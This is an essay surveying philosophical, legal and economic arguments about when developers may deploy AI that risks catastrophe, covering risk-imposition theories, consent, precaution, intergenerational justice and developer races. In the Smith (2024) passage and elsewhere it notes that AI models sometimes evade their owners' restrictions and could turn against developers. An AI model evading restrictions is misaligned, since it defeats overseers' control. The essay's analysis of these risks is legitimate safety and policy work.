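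Häggström admits that the taxi and AI cases differ. The taxi's risk is known, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. AI could also do far more good or harm than a taxi ride. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few if any of the eight billion people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all these differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back.

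He is right about consent, and probably about the unknown odds. The stakes are less clear, because the benefit has grown along with the danger. Saving five minutes is trivial compared with a life, but curing most disease is not. In a closer comparison, one of the taxi's passengers is having a heart attack and will die unless the car reaches the hospital in time. Many drivers would then jump, and the other passengers might well agree.

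Häggström borrows the term *Faust parameter* from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI development. Aaronson's is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10 percent. He also warns against applying the limit to one release at a time. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2 percent, developers would have to limit each one to about 0.06 percent.

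### Three accounts of wrongful risk

Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong to impose a risk. It may be wrong because it violates people's rights, because it cannot be justified to each person affected, or because its expected results are bad. To compare these accounts, suppose that launching an AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it ends most disease, which adds 20 years to the life of everyone who receives the cures. Suppose also that the average person has 40 years left, as in Bostrom's models.

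If only expected results matter, the launch is justified because it gives the average person 0.95 × 60 = 57 years instead of 40. If only a tenth of people received the cures, the average would be 0.95 × 42 = 39.9 years, and the launch would be narrowly unjustified.

This account rules out some reasonable kinds of caution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who follows it cannot prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, although many would accept slightly more expected deaths to avoid a disaster. It also favours exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of being killed over exposing a hundred people to a 1 percent chance each, and it gives weight to consent only if consent affects the results.

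On a rights-based account, people may have a right not to be put at risk as well as a right not to be harmed. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. If imposing any risk violates rights, nobody may drive through a town. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions: setting a threshold below which risks violate no rights, and requiring compensation whenever someone infringes a right. It finds serious practical problems with both.

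The launch with a 5 percent chance of extinction would fail both tests. Road accidents kill about 12 in every 100,000 Americans a year, so the launch would expose each person to as much risk of death as roughly 400 years of American traffic. Compensation would have to be paid in advance, since nobody would be alive to pay or receive it after an extinction. Jones values preventing one death at $10 million, which puts the compensation for a 5 percent chance of dying at $500,000 a person, or nearly six years of American GDP per head.

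Rights theorists can allow some exceptions. The encyclopedia suggests that people may expose someone to a risk as part of a fair social system that benefits that person. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but all benefit from being able to drive. On this view, the launch might be acceptable if everyone received the cures, but not if nine people in ten bore the risk without benefiting.

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) proposes rethinking risk instead of rights, by separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. When a careful driver's brakes fail, the failure is abnormal. This approach probably would not excuse launching an AI that might evade its owners' restrictions, because existing models sometimes do the same on a smaller scale, and so the evasion would not be abnormal.

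The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism requires people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to many people do not together outweigh a heavy loss to one. *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008) considers how the theory might let people accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a person's objection by their prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by the outcome (*ex post*). Judged by prospects, the launch looks acceptable if everyone receives the cures. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left could expect 76 more years, and a patient with weeks to live could expect about 19. People who would not receive the cures could expect 38 years instead of 40. Their objection to losing two years is weaker than the patient's claim to 19, so even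 a launch that helps only a tenth of people might be allowed. Those left out could still reasonably demand a share of the cures if sharing were feasible.

Looking at outcomes gives a less definite answer. A healthy child loses almost a whole life if the AI kills everyone, and so does a child with cancer if the developer never launches it. Their objections are about equally strong, and this version does not discount the healthy child's objection even if catastrophe was unlikely. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds problems with both versions and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

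*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes weighing objections by the objective risk, which may differ from people's estimates of it. This distinction could matter a great deal for AI, because once developers have built a system, its design may already determine whether it will turn against them. In that case, the 5 percent measures only their ignorance. If the system is dangerous, everyone has an overwhelming objection to launching it. This would explain why the victims were wronged, but it gives little guidance to a developer who cannot tell whether its system is dangerous.

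The accounts differ most clearly when waiting is possible. Suppose a year of research would cut the risk from 5 to 4 percent. On average, 82 million fewer people would die in the launch, while about 62 million people die of all causes in a year. Waiting would also raise average life expectancy from 57 to 57.5 years. Someone who cares only about expected results should therefore wait.

Contractualists who judge by prospects should launch now, because waiting would cause the dying patient to lose 19 years, while a healthy person would gain less than one year from it. If nobody knew who would die that year, each person would face a 0.76 percent chance of losing about 19 years, an average loss of less than two months, and everyone should prefer to wait. Suikkanen reports the general complaint that this version of contractualism gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are,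 and this reversal is a good example.

| Account | Everyone gets the cures | Only a tenth get them | A year's wait would cut the risk to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Wrong, unless the exchange is fair | Wrong | Wrong now, and probably still wrong in a year |
| Justifiable to each person, judged by prospects | Allowed | Allowed only if wider sharing is impossible | Launch now |
| Expected results | Allowed | Narrowly wrong | Wait |

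### Consent to delay

Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Häggström accepts that this would halt technological progress, and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not fit projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a public statement with a similar condition. The statement's tens of thousands of signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in".

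A vote would not solve the problem of consent, because the losing side would face the same danger as everyone else. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects to shared limits on risk because people differ in how much risk they will accept, and some could reasonably reject any given limit. Cautious people can avoid skiing, but they cannot choose a lower risk of extinction than bold people face.

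Delay also happens without everyone's consent. A majority that votes to wait decides for dying patients who would gladly accept the risk of deploying now. People not yet born can consent neither to going without the cures nor to living with dangerous AI. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noting that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. A lack of consent therefore cannot settle the question in favour of delay.

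The people who die waiting have a real but limited complaint. A dying patient may risk his own life on an experimental drug, but launching the AI would risk everyone else's life too. The launch might kill people who were otherwise safe, whereas a delay would leave the patient to die of disease. Supporters of delay cannot rely solely on this difference between killing and letting die, because a government that stops a willing developer is also preventing a rescue. It needs a good reason to do so, such as protecting other people from a 5 percent chance of death.

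The complaint becomes stronger as the delay gets longer. At the present rate, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay and about 3 billion during a fifty-year one. Under a permanent ban, every later generation would have the same complaint. A temporary delay at least leaves later voters able to launch the system, while a failed launch would leave nobody to reconsider. (The non-identity problem complicates the complaints of people born much later, but it does so whether we launch or wait.)

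### The precautionary principle

When people cannot agree on the odds, they often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) traces its development in international law. Under its weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form appears in the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood ...". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Häggström similarly wants AI developers to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy.

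The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strict precaution threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each may be dangerous. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could leave people exposed to an engineered pandemic that AI might have stopped. Enforcing the ban could require so much surveillance that a later government could use it to set up a dictatorship. Nobody fully understands these dangers either, so someone who applied strict precaution consistently could neither launch the AI nor ban it.

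The weak form avoids this contradiction but gives much less guidance. It removes one excuse for doing nothing about AI risk or pandemics, but a government cannot use it to decide what to do when protecting against one danger increases the other.

Sunstein proposed a narrower *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Under it, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and choose the least costly measures that provide it. This is more useful than general caution, but it too is hard to apply if both launching and withholding an AI could end in catastrophe, because widening the margin against one danger may narrow the margin against the other.

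Rough probabilities can help people compare the danger of launching with the danger of waiting. Suppose again that other threats carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, which a successful AI would remove. A ten-year delay would then make catastrophe less likely if it cut the launch risk from 5 percent to below about 4 percent. Under a permanent ban, the cumulative risk from the other threats would pass 5 percent after 51 years. If nobody can estimate the probabilities even roughly, the principle does not rank the two dangers, and people need another reason to choose, such as preferring the course they can still reverse.

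### What international law may require

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the precautionary principle combined with the right to life. They regard precaution as a general principle of international law because governments have extended it from environmental protection to public health. They also argue that the right to life obliges governments to protect people from foreseeable threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

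Governments can have a duty to act against a danger that is neither certain nor immediate. In a 2022 case against Australia, the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that governments must act against marine pollution from greenhouse gases even without scientific certainty. By analogy, governments would have to assess the danger from AI, license and supervise its developers, and cooperate with one another. They would also have duties to people abroad whom an AI developed on their territory might endanger.

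Other decisions give precaution less legal weight. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of a precautionary approach. Druzin and his co-authors think AI developers should have to prove their products safe, but they acknowledge that reversing the burden lacks enough international support. They also accept that human rights law does not yet bind private companies directly, so governments would have to impose the rules.

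None of the rulings the three lawyers rely on concerns AI, and it is hard to extend reasoning about rising seas to a danger whose existence scientists still dispute. The right to life may also favour deployment, since UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to improve health and protect life. The argument reasonably supports a duty on governments to assess and supervise dangerous AI, but gives much less support to a duty to delay it. The lawyers leave open what form regulation should take.

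### When the danger comes later

In the 5 percent case, the whole risk comes at the launch, so the people who hope to benefit also bear the danger. That changes if the danger grows with time. Suppose a technology ends most disease immediately, while its hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. The cumulative hazard after T years is then 0.00005 × T², and people of different ages face very different risks:

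| Person | Chance of a catastrophe during their expected lifetime |
|---|---|
| Aged 70 today, with 15 years left | 1% |
| Aged 20 today, with 60 years left | 16% |
| Born 40 years from now, with a life of 80 years | 47% |

The last figure assumes the world survives until that person is born. All three people receive the cures, but the youngest faces about forty times the risk of the oldest. The 70-year-old therefore cannot justify the technology by comparing it to driving, where people who endanger others accept a similar danger in return. Someone born later might have good reason to reject the exchange even if everyone alive at the start had voted for it.

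Compensation could make the exchange fairer if the later harm fell short of extinction. To cover $1 billion of damage 50 years from now, people could invest about $228 million today at 3 percent a year. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, thinks that victims of risky but socially useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. He argues that contractualists who judge only by people's prospects cannot explain why. Extinction would leave nobody to give or receive compensation, so people today would have to provide it in advance. They could leave later generations wealth and better medicine, but neither would make up for a high risk of extinction if those generations could do nothing to lower it.

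The founders' responsibility therefore depends heavily on whether later generations can still control the technology. In this example, the chance of a catastrophe is 8 percent over the first 40 years and 51 percent over the first 120. If people living in year 40 can shut the technology down without unreasonable losses, they can decide for themselves whether its benefits justify the danger from then on, and the founders are responsible mainly for the 8 percent. But if the technology has spread beyond anyone's control, the founders are also responsible for much more of the later risk.

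To give their successors a real choice, the founders would have to pass on a reliable way to stop the technology, people who knew how to shut it down, and hospitals that could manage without it. A legal right to switch it off would be of little use if using that right meant closing the hospitals.

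## Why successive generations may choose badly

The people who create a technology have to spend time and money to keep it under control, and much of the benefit goes to people they will never meet. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has modelled what happens when each generation in turn has to choose whether to do this.

### Passing the costs on

In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, Gardiner (2022) imagines a series of generations that never overlap. Each cares only about its own time and can affect later generations but not earlier ones. Each can also do something that brings it a modest benefit but severely harms every later generation. Gardiner calls this the "tyranny of the contemporary".

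Suppose the benefit is 1 unit and the cost to each later generation is 3:

| Generation | If all take the benefit | If all refrain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |
| Third | 1 − 6 = −5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 − 9 = −8 | 0 |
| Tenth | 1 − 27 = −26 | 0 |

Every generation except the first would be better off if all of them refrained. Yet each generation gains 1 unit by taking the benefit, whatever the others do. By the time the fourth generation chooses, its predecessors have already reduced its payoff by 9 units, so it ends up with −8 if it takes the benefit and −9 if it refrains.

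*A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2006) compares the choices of successive generations with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by cheating although both would prefer that neither cheated. People alive at the same time can often escape the dilemma by agreeing on penalties or dealing with each other repeatedly, but generations that never meet can't do either. The first generation also has no selfish reason to want an agreement, and if it takes the benefit, the second gets nothing in return for not doing the same.

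A technology that grows more dangerous fits this pattern if the danger lags behind the benefit. Suppose each generation lasts 30 years and improves the technology once. The improvement helps that generation immediately, but adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate after that generation has died. The first generation faces no risk from the technology. The second faces a 3 percent chance of catastrophe in its lifetime, the fifth 11 percent and the eleventh 26 percent. Because a generation's own improvement never endangers it, a selfish generation would always go ahead.

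Gardiner adds that a generation in serious trouble may be justified in harming its successors in self-defence. For example, people who inherited cheap tools for making pathogens might rush to deploy a barely tested AI to protect themselves, leaving their children with both dangers.

His main example is climate change, where carbon dioxide emitted today will warm the planet for centuries. The model fits AI less well, because many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within decades. A developer who causes one in 2035 will probably die in it, so selfishness towards later generations can't be the main explanation for that risk. The model fits slower dangers better, such as the gradual spread of weapons knowledge or a growing dependence on systems nobody can switch off. Antibiotics, a familiar case, cure patients now, but heavy use breeds resistant bacteria, and Intergenerational Justice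 Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022) describes this as unjustly making later generations vulnerable again.

### Generations that overlap and learn

Real generations overlap, and each can learn from what happened to the one before. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, models both facts. Each generation lives for two periods, youth and old age, and decides while young whether to use a risky technology. Using it gives the young a benefit s and the old nothing. The technology may be harmless. If it is dangerous, each period of use has a chance λ of causing a temporary catastrophe, which does 1 unit of damage each to the young and the old. After that, everybody knows the technology is dangerous and stops using it.

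Let p be the probability that people give to the technology being dangerous. If they use it for a period and nothing happens, that probability falls to

p′ = p(1 − λ) / (1 − pλ).

If they don't use it, they learn nothing and p stays the same.

A short-sighted generation, which ignores its own old age, uses the technology when the benefit s is greater than pλ, that is, when p is below s/λ. If s is 0.1 and λ is 50 percent, it uses the technology when p is below 20 percent.

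A generation that thinks ahead must also consider what the next one will do, because it will still be alive to suffer the consequences. Pitsuwan looks for limits that are *stable*, meaning that no generation gains by departing from the limit if all the others follow it. For example, if people give old age 70 percent of the weight they give youth, any limit from 15 to 31 percent is stable.

Too much use can be stable. Suppose the custom is to use the technology whenever p is below 30 percent, and p is now 25 percent. The expected damage to the young is 0.125, which is more than the benefit. But if they refrain, the next generation will use the technology anyway, and their expected loss in old age is 0.088. If they use it, their expected net loss is 0.025 now and 0.044 in old age, a total of 0.069. The total is lower because a catastrophe now would deter the next generation from using the technology.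 Pitsuwan writes that a generation that expects its successor to "sabotage the world" would rather act first and get some of the benefits.

Too little use can also be stable. Suppose the custom is to use the technology only when p is at most 15 percent, and p is now 18 percent. Using it would give the young a net gain of 0.01. But a quiet period would lower p to 10 percent, and the next generation would then start using the technology, causing the first an expected loss of 0.032 in old age. The first generation therefore refrains, as does every later one, and if the technology is harmless, nobody finds out.

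### When selfish generations get it right

Pitsuwan compares these limits with the one an ideal planner would set for all generations together. The planner is more cautious than the young in one respect, because she counts the damage to the old. She is bolder in another, because what one generation learns is useful to all that follow. Which consideration is stronger depends on how much weight she gives to the future. With the same benefit and danger as before, and periods of about 35 years, the limits are:

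| Weight on the next period | Planner's limit | Stable limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (discounting at 3% a year) | 12% | 17% to 24% | Always too much use |
| 0.7 (about 1% a year) | 19% | 15% to 31% | Can match the planner |
| 0.95 (about 0.15% a year) | 54% | 14% to 38% | Always too little use |

A match is possible for any weight between 0.57 and 0.89, but nothing guides the generations to the right limit within the stable range. Pitsuwan thinks the short-sighted limit of 20 percent may be the likeliest to take hold, since it is stable at every discount rate. In the middle row, that is almost exactly what the planner wants, but only by luck. The young ignore both the harm to the old and the value of information to later generations, and the two mistakes happen to nearly cancel out.

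The planner's 54 percent makes sense here only because the catastrophe is temporary and the knowledge is permanent. It would be reckless if the catastrophe were existential.

### Sharing power between young and old

In the basic model, the young decide alone. The old share the risk, but Pitsuwan finds that giving them an equal say always leads to too little use. In the middle row of the table, the highest stable limit falls from 31 to 12 percent, well below the planner's 19. The two generations deciding together take account of the harm to the old, but they still give no weight to the value of information to later generations.

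An unequal split of power between the young and the old can work when the young would otherwise use the technology too much. In the top row, giving the young about 62 percent of the power makes the planner's limit stable. No split helps in the bottom row, because use is already too low there and the old would reduce it further.

Applying these shares to AI would be a mistake. In Pitsuwan's model, old people gain nothing from the technology. In Bostrom's, they are the ones in a hurry, because a successful launch might save their lives, so giving them more power would lead to more haste.

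### If the catastrophe is permanent

Pitsuwan also considers permanent damage. In the middle row, it lowers the planner's limit from 19 to 6 percent and the stable limits to between 10 and 15 percent. Generations no longer try to act before their successors, because people who cause permanent damage in youth still suffer from it in old age.

When people cannot recover from the catastrophe, Pitsuwan's formulas imply that all the stable limits are too high for every benefit, danger and discount rate the model allows. A selfish generation counts the damage only for the two periods it is alive, while the planner counts it forever. Generations can therefore be too cautious only when people can recover.

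This is the most relevant result for existential risk, and it supports restraint. In the model, however, later generations live and suffer the damage, so it does not quite describe extinction. If they never existed, a planner would reach a similar conclusion only by counting their absence as a loss. The planner would also have less reason to experiment on everyone if laboratory research could reveal the danger.

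### When the danger grows faster than confidence

In Pitsuwan's main model, the technology never becomes more dangerous. Each period without a catastrophe makes people more confident, so a society that starts using the technology continues until one happens. The following extension, which is not Pitsuwan's, lets the potential damage grow.

The short-sighted generation in the earlier example has a benefit of 0.1, a λ of 50 percent and a limit of 20 percent. It thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, so it goes ahead. Nothing happens, and the chance falls to 8 percent. If the technology had stayed the same, the next generation could use it with less worry.

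But suppose the technology has become more capable and a catastrophe would now do three times as much damage. The limit is then a third of what it was, or 6.7 percent. The next generation should stop, even though it has better evidence of safety than its parents had when they rightly went ahead.

One quiet period justifies continuing only if the damage has grown less than about 2.5-fold. The limit depends on damage relative to benefit, so it would still be 20 percent if both had tripled. Advocates of speed could argue that AI's benefits will grow as fast as its dangers. That is plausible for economic damage but less so for extinction, because extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer.

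Pitsuwan's appendix covers a related case with only two generations, in which λ can rise and people can use the technology at less than full scale. Suppose p is 15 percent and λ will rise from 50 to 90 percent. The first generation would then use the technology at only 58 percent of full scale, to keep the second in doubt about its safety. If the first generation used it more and nothing went wrong, the second would feel safe enough to start, and the first would face the greater danger in old age. Honest advice about the rising danger would be a better way to make the second generation careful, but selfish successors would ignore any part of the danger that fell on later generations.

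### What a generation should hand on

The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. *Justice Across Generations* (Gentile and Sacconi, 2026) recounts how he extended this idea to what each generation owes the next. At first he supposed that the people choosing would care about their descendants, as heads of families do. Brian Barry objected that justice should not depend on parental feeling. Rawls later dropped the assumption and argued for his *just savings principle*, under which each generation should save at the rate it would have wanted earlier generations to follow.

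The principle clearly requires every generation in Gardiner's model to refrain. The fourth generation lost 3 units for each predecessor that took the benefit and would lose only 1 by refraining, so it would have wanted everybody to refrain. The first generation has the same duty, although it had no predecessors to benefit from. Rawls therefore provides a moral reason to refrain that self-interest does not. But he can't provide a penalty for breaking the rule, and David Heyd points out that if one generation breaks it, later ones can do nothing to correct the injustice.

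Rawls was concerned mainly with wealth, natural resources and just institutions. With a technology whose danger is rising, the kind of inheritance matters as much as its size. In the example where the damage triples, the second generation gets a benefit of 0.1 from the technology but can expect 0.122 of damage. These inheritances would help it in different ways:

| Inheritance | Second generation's expected result | Chance of catastrophe |
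|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no way to stop | −0.022 | 4% |
| Extra wealth worth 0.022 | 0 | 4% |
| The ability to withdraw the technology | 0 | 0% |
| Research that halves λ | +0.039 | 2% |

Safety knowledge has the best expected result here because it lets people keep the benefit. The ability to withdraw is better insurance, and it becomes more valuable as the danger grows. If the damage tripled again after another quiet period, the third generation would lose 0.09 by being unable to stop, about four times as much as the second lost. *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice* (Doorn, 2025) likewise emphasises preserving options and avoiding irreversible loss. Wealth helps only if people can spend it on safety, as they do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

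A selfish generation would probably leave its successors wealth but too little safety research. It can enjoy the wealth itself before passing it on. Safety research that takes 50 years to produce benefits is a back-loaded good, Gardiner's term in *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* for a good that burdens the generation that produces it and benefits only later ones. He expects every generation to produce too little of such goods.

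Knowledge also disappears if nobody uses it. In the 2000s, American officials refurbishing nuclear warheads found that they no longer knew how to make a material codenamed Fogbank. They had kept few records, and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. A society that relied on AI for a generation could similarly lose the skills to manage without it.

### Whether generations can reciprocate

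Many theories of justice rest on reciprocity, the idea that people owe a fair return to those who cooperate with them. Later generations are in a poor position to demand one. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) explains that living people gain nothing by saving for later generations, who cannot threaten them.

The philosopher Joseph Heath is more hopeful. He thinks generations can cooperate in a chain, as they do with state pensions, where workers support the retired because they expect younger people to support them in turn. Once such an arrangement exists, he argues, it determines the rational strategy for every generation, so nobody has a reason to renegotiate it.

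That works for pensions because a generation that cheats overlaps with the people who could punish it. Those people could in principle also enforce restraint over technology, for instance by cutting the pensions of a generation that had left them something dangerous. But they would have to notice the danger while that generation was still collecting its pensions. Heath's chain could therefore help with dangers that appear within a few decades, but would hardly help with the slower ones that Gardiner's model explains best.

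Others look for a form of reciprocity that needs no exchange. Gentile and Sacconi describe Christie Hartley's proposal that citizens owe it to one another to maintain a society of free and equal people, a project they expect their successors to continue. On this view, citizens who leave their successors unable to continue the project fail their own contemporaries. Tiziana Andina doubts that reciprocity can extend that far, and would instead treat past, present and future people as members of one political community.

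Hartley's version suits dangerous technology better than an exchange of benefits does. People who inherit a technology they can't switch off have lost some of their power to govern themselves, even if the technology makes them rich and never harms them.

Anja Karnein and Gardiner also disagree about how much harm a generation must do before special institutions should step in. Karnein would reserve them for policies that force later people to permanently spend most of their creative energies on avoiding disaster. Gardiner replies with the example of a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving country and runs it down out of laziness, while taking care to stay just within Karnein's limit. He is right that this generation behaves badly. But Karnein's test may be strict enough for decisions about AI, since a technology that needed constant guarding against extinction would probably exceed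 that limit.

### Who speaks for later generations

The models assume that generations are selfish, but real people are often less selfish than that. Gardiner thinks the main problem is that many people care about the future but have no institutions through which their concern can affect policy. If so, the right institutions could substantially improve generations' choices.

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. The Secretary-General had proposed a special envoy to promote it, but governments agreed only to "take note" of the proposal, according to *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page of the United Nations' progress tracker. That October, the United Nations University reported that the envoy would be in place quite soon. Nobody had filled the post by August 2026, when Tilbury (2026) reviewed progress in *Future Generations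 in Global Governance*.

Tilbury thinks less visible work may matter as much, such as a network of officials responsible for future generations across the UN. According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 31*, the network's first meeting is planned for early 2026, and guidance on carrying out the Declaration is still being developed. Governments will review progress in 2028. These are administrative steps, and it is hard to point to a decision about a dangerous technology that the Declaration has changed.

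The School of International Futures, a nonprofit that campaigns for the envoy, suggests in *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* that philanthropists could help pay for the post. That might get an envoy appointed, but governments unwilling to pay for one may also be unwilling to listen to one.

Some countries have gone further and created official "guardians" of future generations. The United Nations University gives Wales, Hungary and Finland as examples. A Welsh law of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner who can review those decisions and recommend changes. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway that the commissioner had opposed and that would have cost more than £1 billion. This is probably the best-known case in which the commissioner may have influenced a decision, but the first minister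 cited the road's cost and its damage to the environment, so he might have cancelled it anyway. The commissioner cannot overrule a public body and has no authority over private companies, which develop most advanced AI.

Stronger offices have not lasted well. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner in 2001 who could ask for time to examine bills, and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then merged the post into its general ombudsman's office in 2012. Future people can't vote to keep their representatives, so the offices most likely to survive are those that cost little and that governments can easily ignore.

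Gardiner considers a UN envoy "woefully inadequate" and wants a global constitutional convention to design permanent institutions that represent people centuries or millennia ahead. He accepts that national governments would have to give up some authority. Karnein worries that people today would use such institutions to promote their own interpretation of what future people want. Gardiner answers that all institutions carry a risk of bias, and that people today can overturn arrangements that harm them while future people cannot. His answer is fair, but such a convention would take many years to set up, and governments may have to decide about advanced AI much sooner.

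A narrower mandate would be easier to create and might do more good. Pitsuwan's results suggest that a guardian should not oppose every risky technology, because later generations also lose if nobody learns whether a useful one is safe. If people could recover from the worst outcome, the guardian could press developers to run careful trials and publish the results. Otherwise, it could insist that, before deployment, developers demonstrate a working way to withdraw the technology, and that they retest that method whenever the technology becomes more capable.

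## Limiting the pace when rivals may not wait

Even if people agreed on the best date to deploy a technology, every leading developer would need to wait until then. Suppose three companies could each launch a dangerous AI today with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a year of safety work would halve that risk. If all three wait, the risk falls to 10 percent. If only one waits, the risk stays at about 20 percent because the other two launch, and the cautious company loses its customers.

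*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two company heads speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

### Racing past the point where both would rather stop

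In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms improve a technology until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Only development creates this risk, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Until then, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is.

A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as

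yearly percentage rise in profits from further development > yearly hazard rate.

The model assumes that this rise is at least as large when the rival's technology is more advanced. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and grows by one percentage point with each year of development. If another year would raise a monopolist's profits by 2 percent, the monopolist stops after two years. If two firms are level after five years and another year would raise either one's profits by 5 percent, competition can push them to year five but no further. The chance of a disaster along the way is about 2 percent for the monopolist and up to 12 percent for the competitors. Even the monopolist may go further than everyone else would like, because it counts only its own lost profits.

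The competitors stop by year five because each can see what the other does. Each firm knows that if it stops then, its rival will notice and stop too, having nobody left to race against. This reasoning weakens if news of a stop arrives late. If the news is very slow, both firms may race until the disaster happens, each expecting the other to continue. If the news is fairly fast, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may continue too long.

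Whether firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. If the suspicion is strong, both firms race to disaster even when both are sensible. With middling trust, they may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Faster news can make things worse here, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

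*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a choice about how carefully to develop. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which makes the result less dangerous. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose by succeeding, presumably because a rival's success would be worse.

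Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms, regulating resources, or letting a cautious public developer enter the race can sometimes improve welfare. The finding about mergers is in tension with competition law, which exists largely to keep companies from combining or agreeing to hold back.

### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government could set the limit itself. The AI Futures Project has proposed a *risk ceiling*, a rule that caps the hazard rate a developer may impose, for example at 1 percent a month. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, so an American slowdown could not safely last much longer than that. Gan examines whether a government could promise to respect both the risk ceiling and the limit on the slowdown's length before it knows how productive safety research will be.

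In Gan's scenario, developers at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The deadline allows them another 12 months, for a total of 30. The ceiling on the hazard rate is 4.9 percent a month for three companies combined. Without any safety research, the final system would exceed that ceiling about 57 times over from use alone, with a hazard rate of 2.8 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month.

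Safety research must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if developers put all their computing power into safety research, so the reduction would take about 17 months, within the 30 available. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take 34 months and the government would have to break one of its promises. The government can keep its promises only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value.

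Even 0.57 may not be enough, because developers who put everything into safety research can't develop anything else. Gan therefore proposes that developers first use all their computing power for safety research for 12 months. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then carry out the original 18 months of development with an eighth of it instead of the usual half, and use the rest for more safety research. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the scenario's full-speed case.

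What the government can promise depends on the lowest productivity it cannot rule out:

| Lowest possible productivity, relative to Gan's assumption | Can it promise both? | Customers' loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% of the value of AI services |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

Customers would get no service for the first 30 months, even though the loss is only 13 percent. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout, but it is hard to see who would pay for those chips while the companies earned nothing. The policy in the last row loses less and stops service for only seven and a half months, and it too leaves a risk of about 8 percent.

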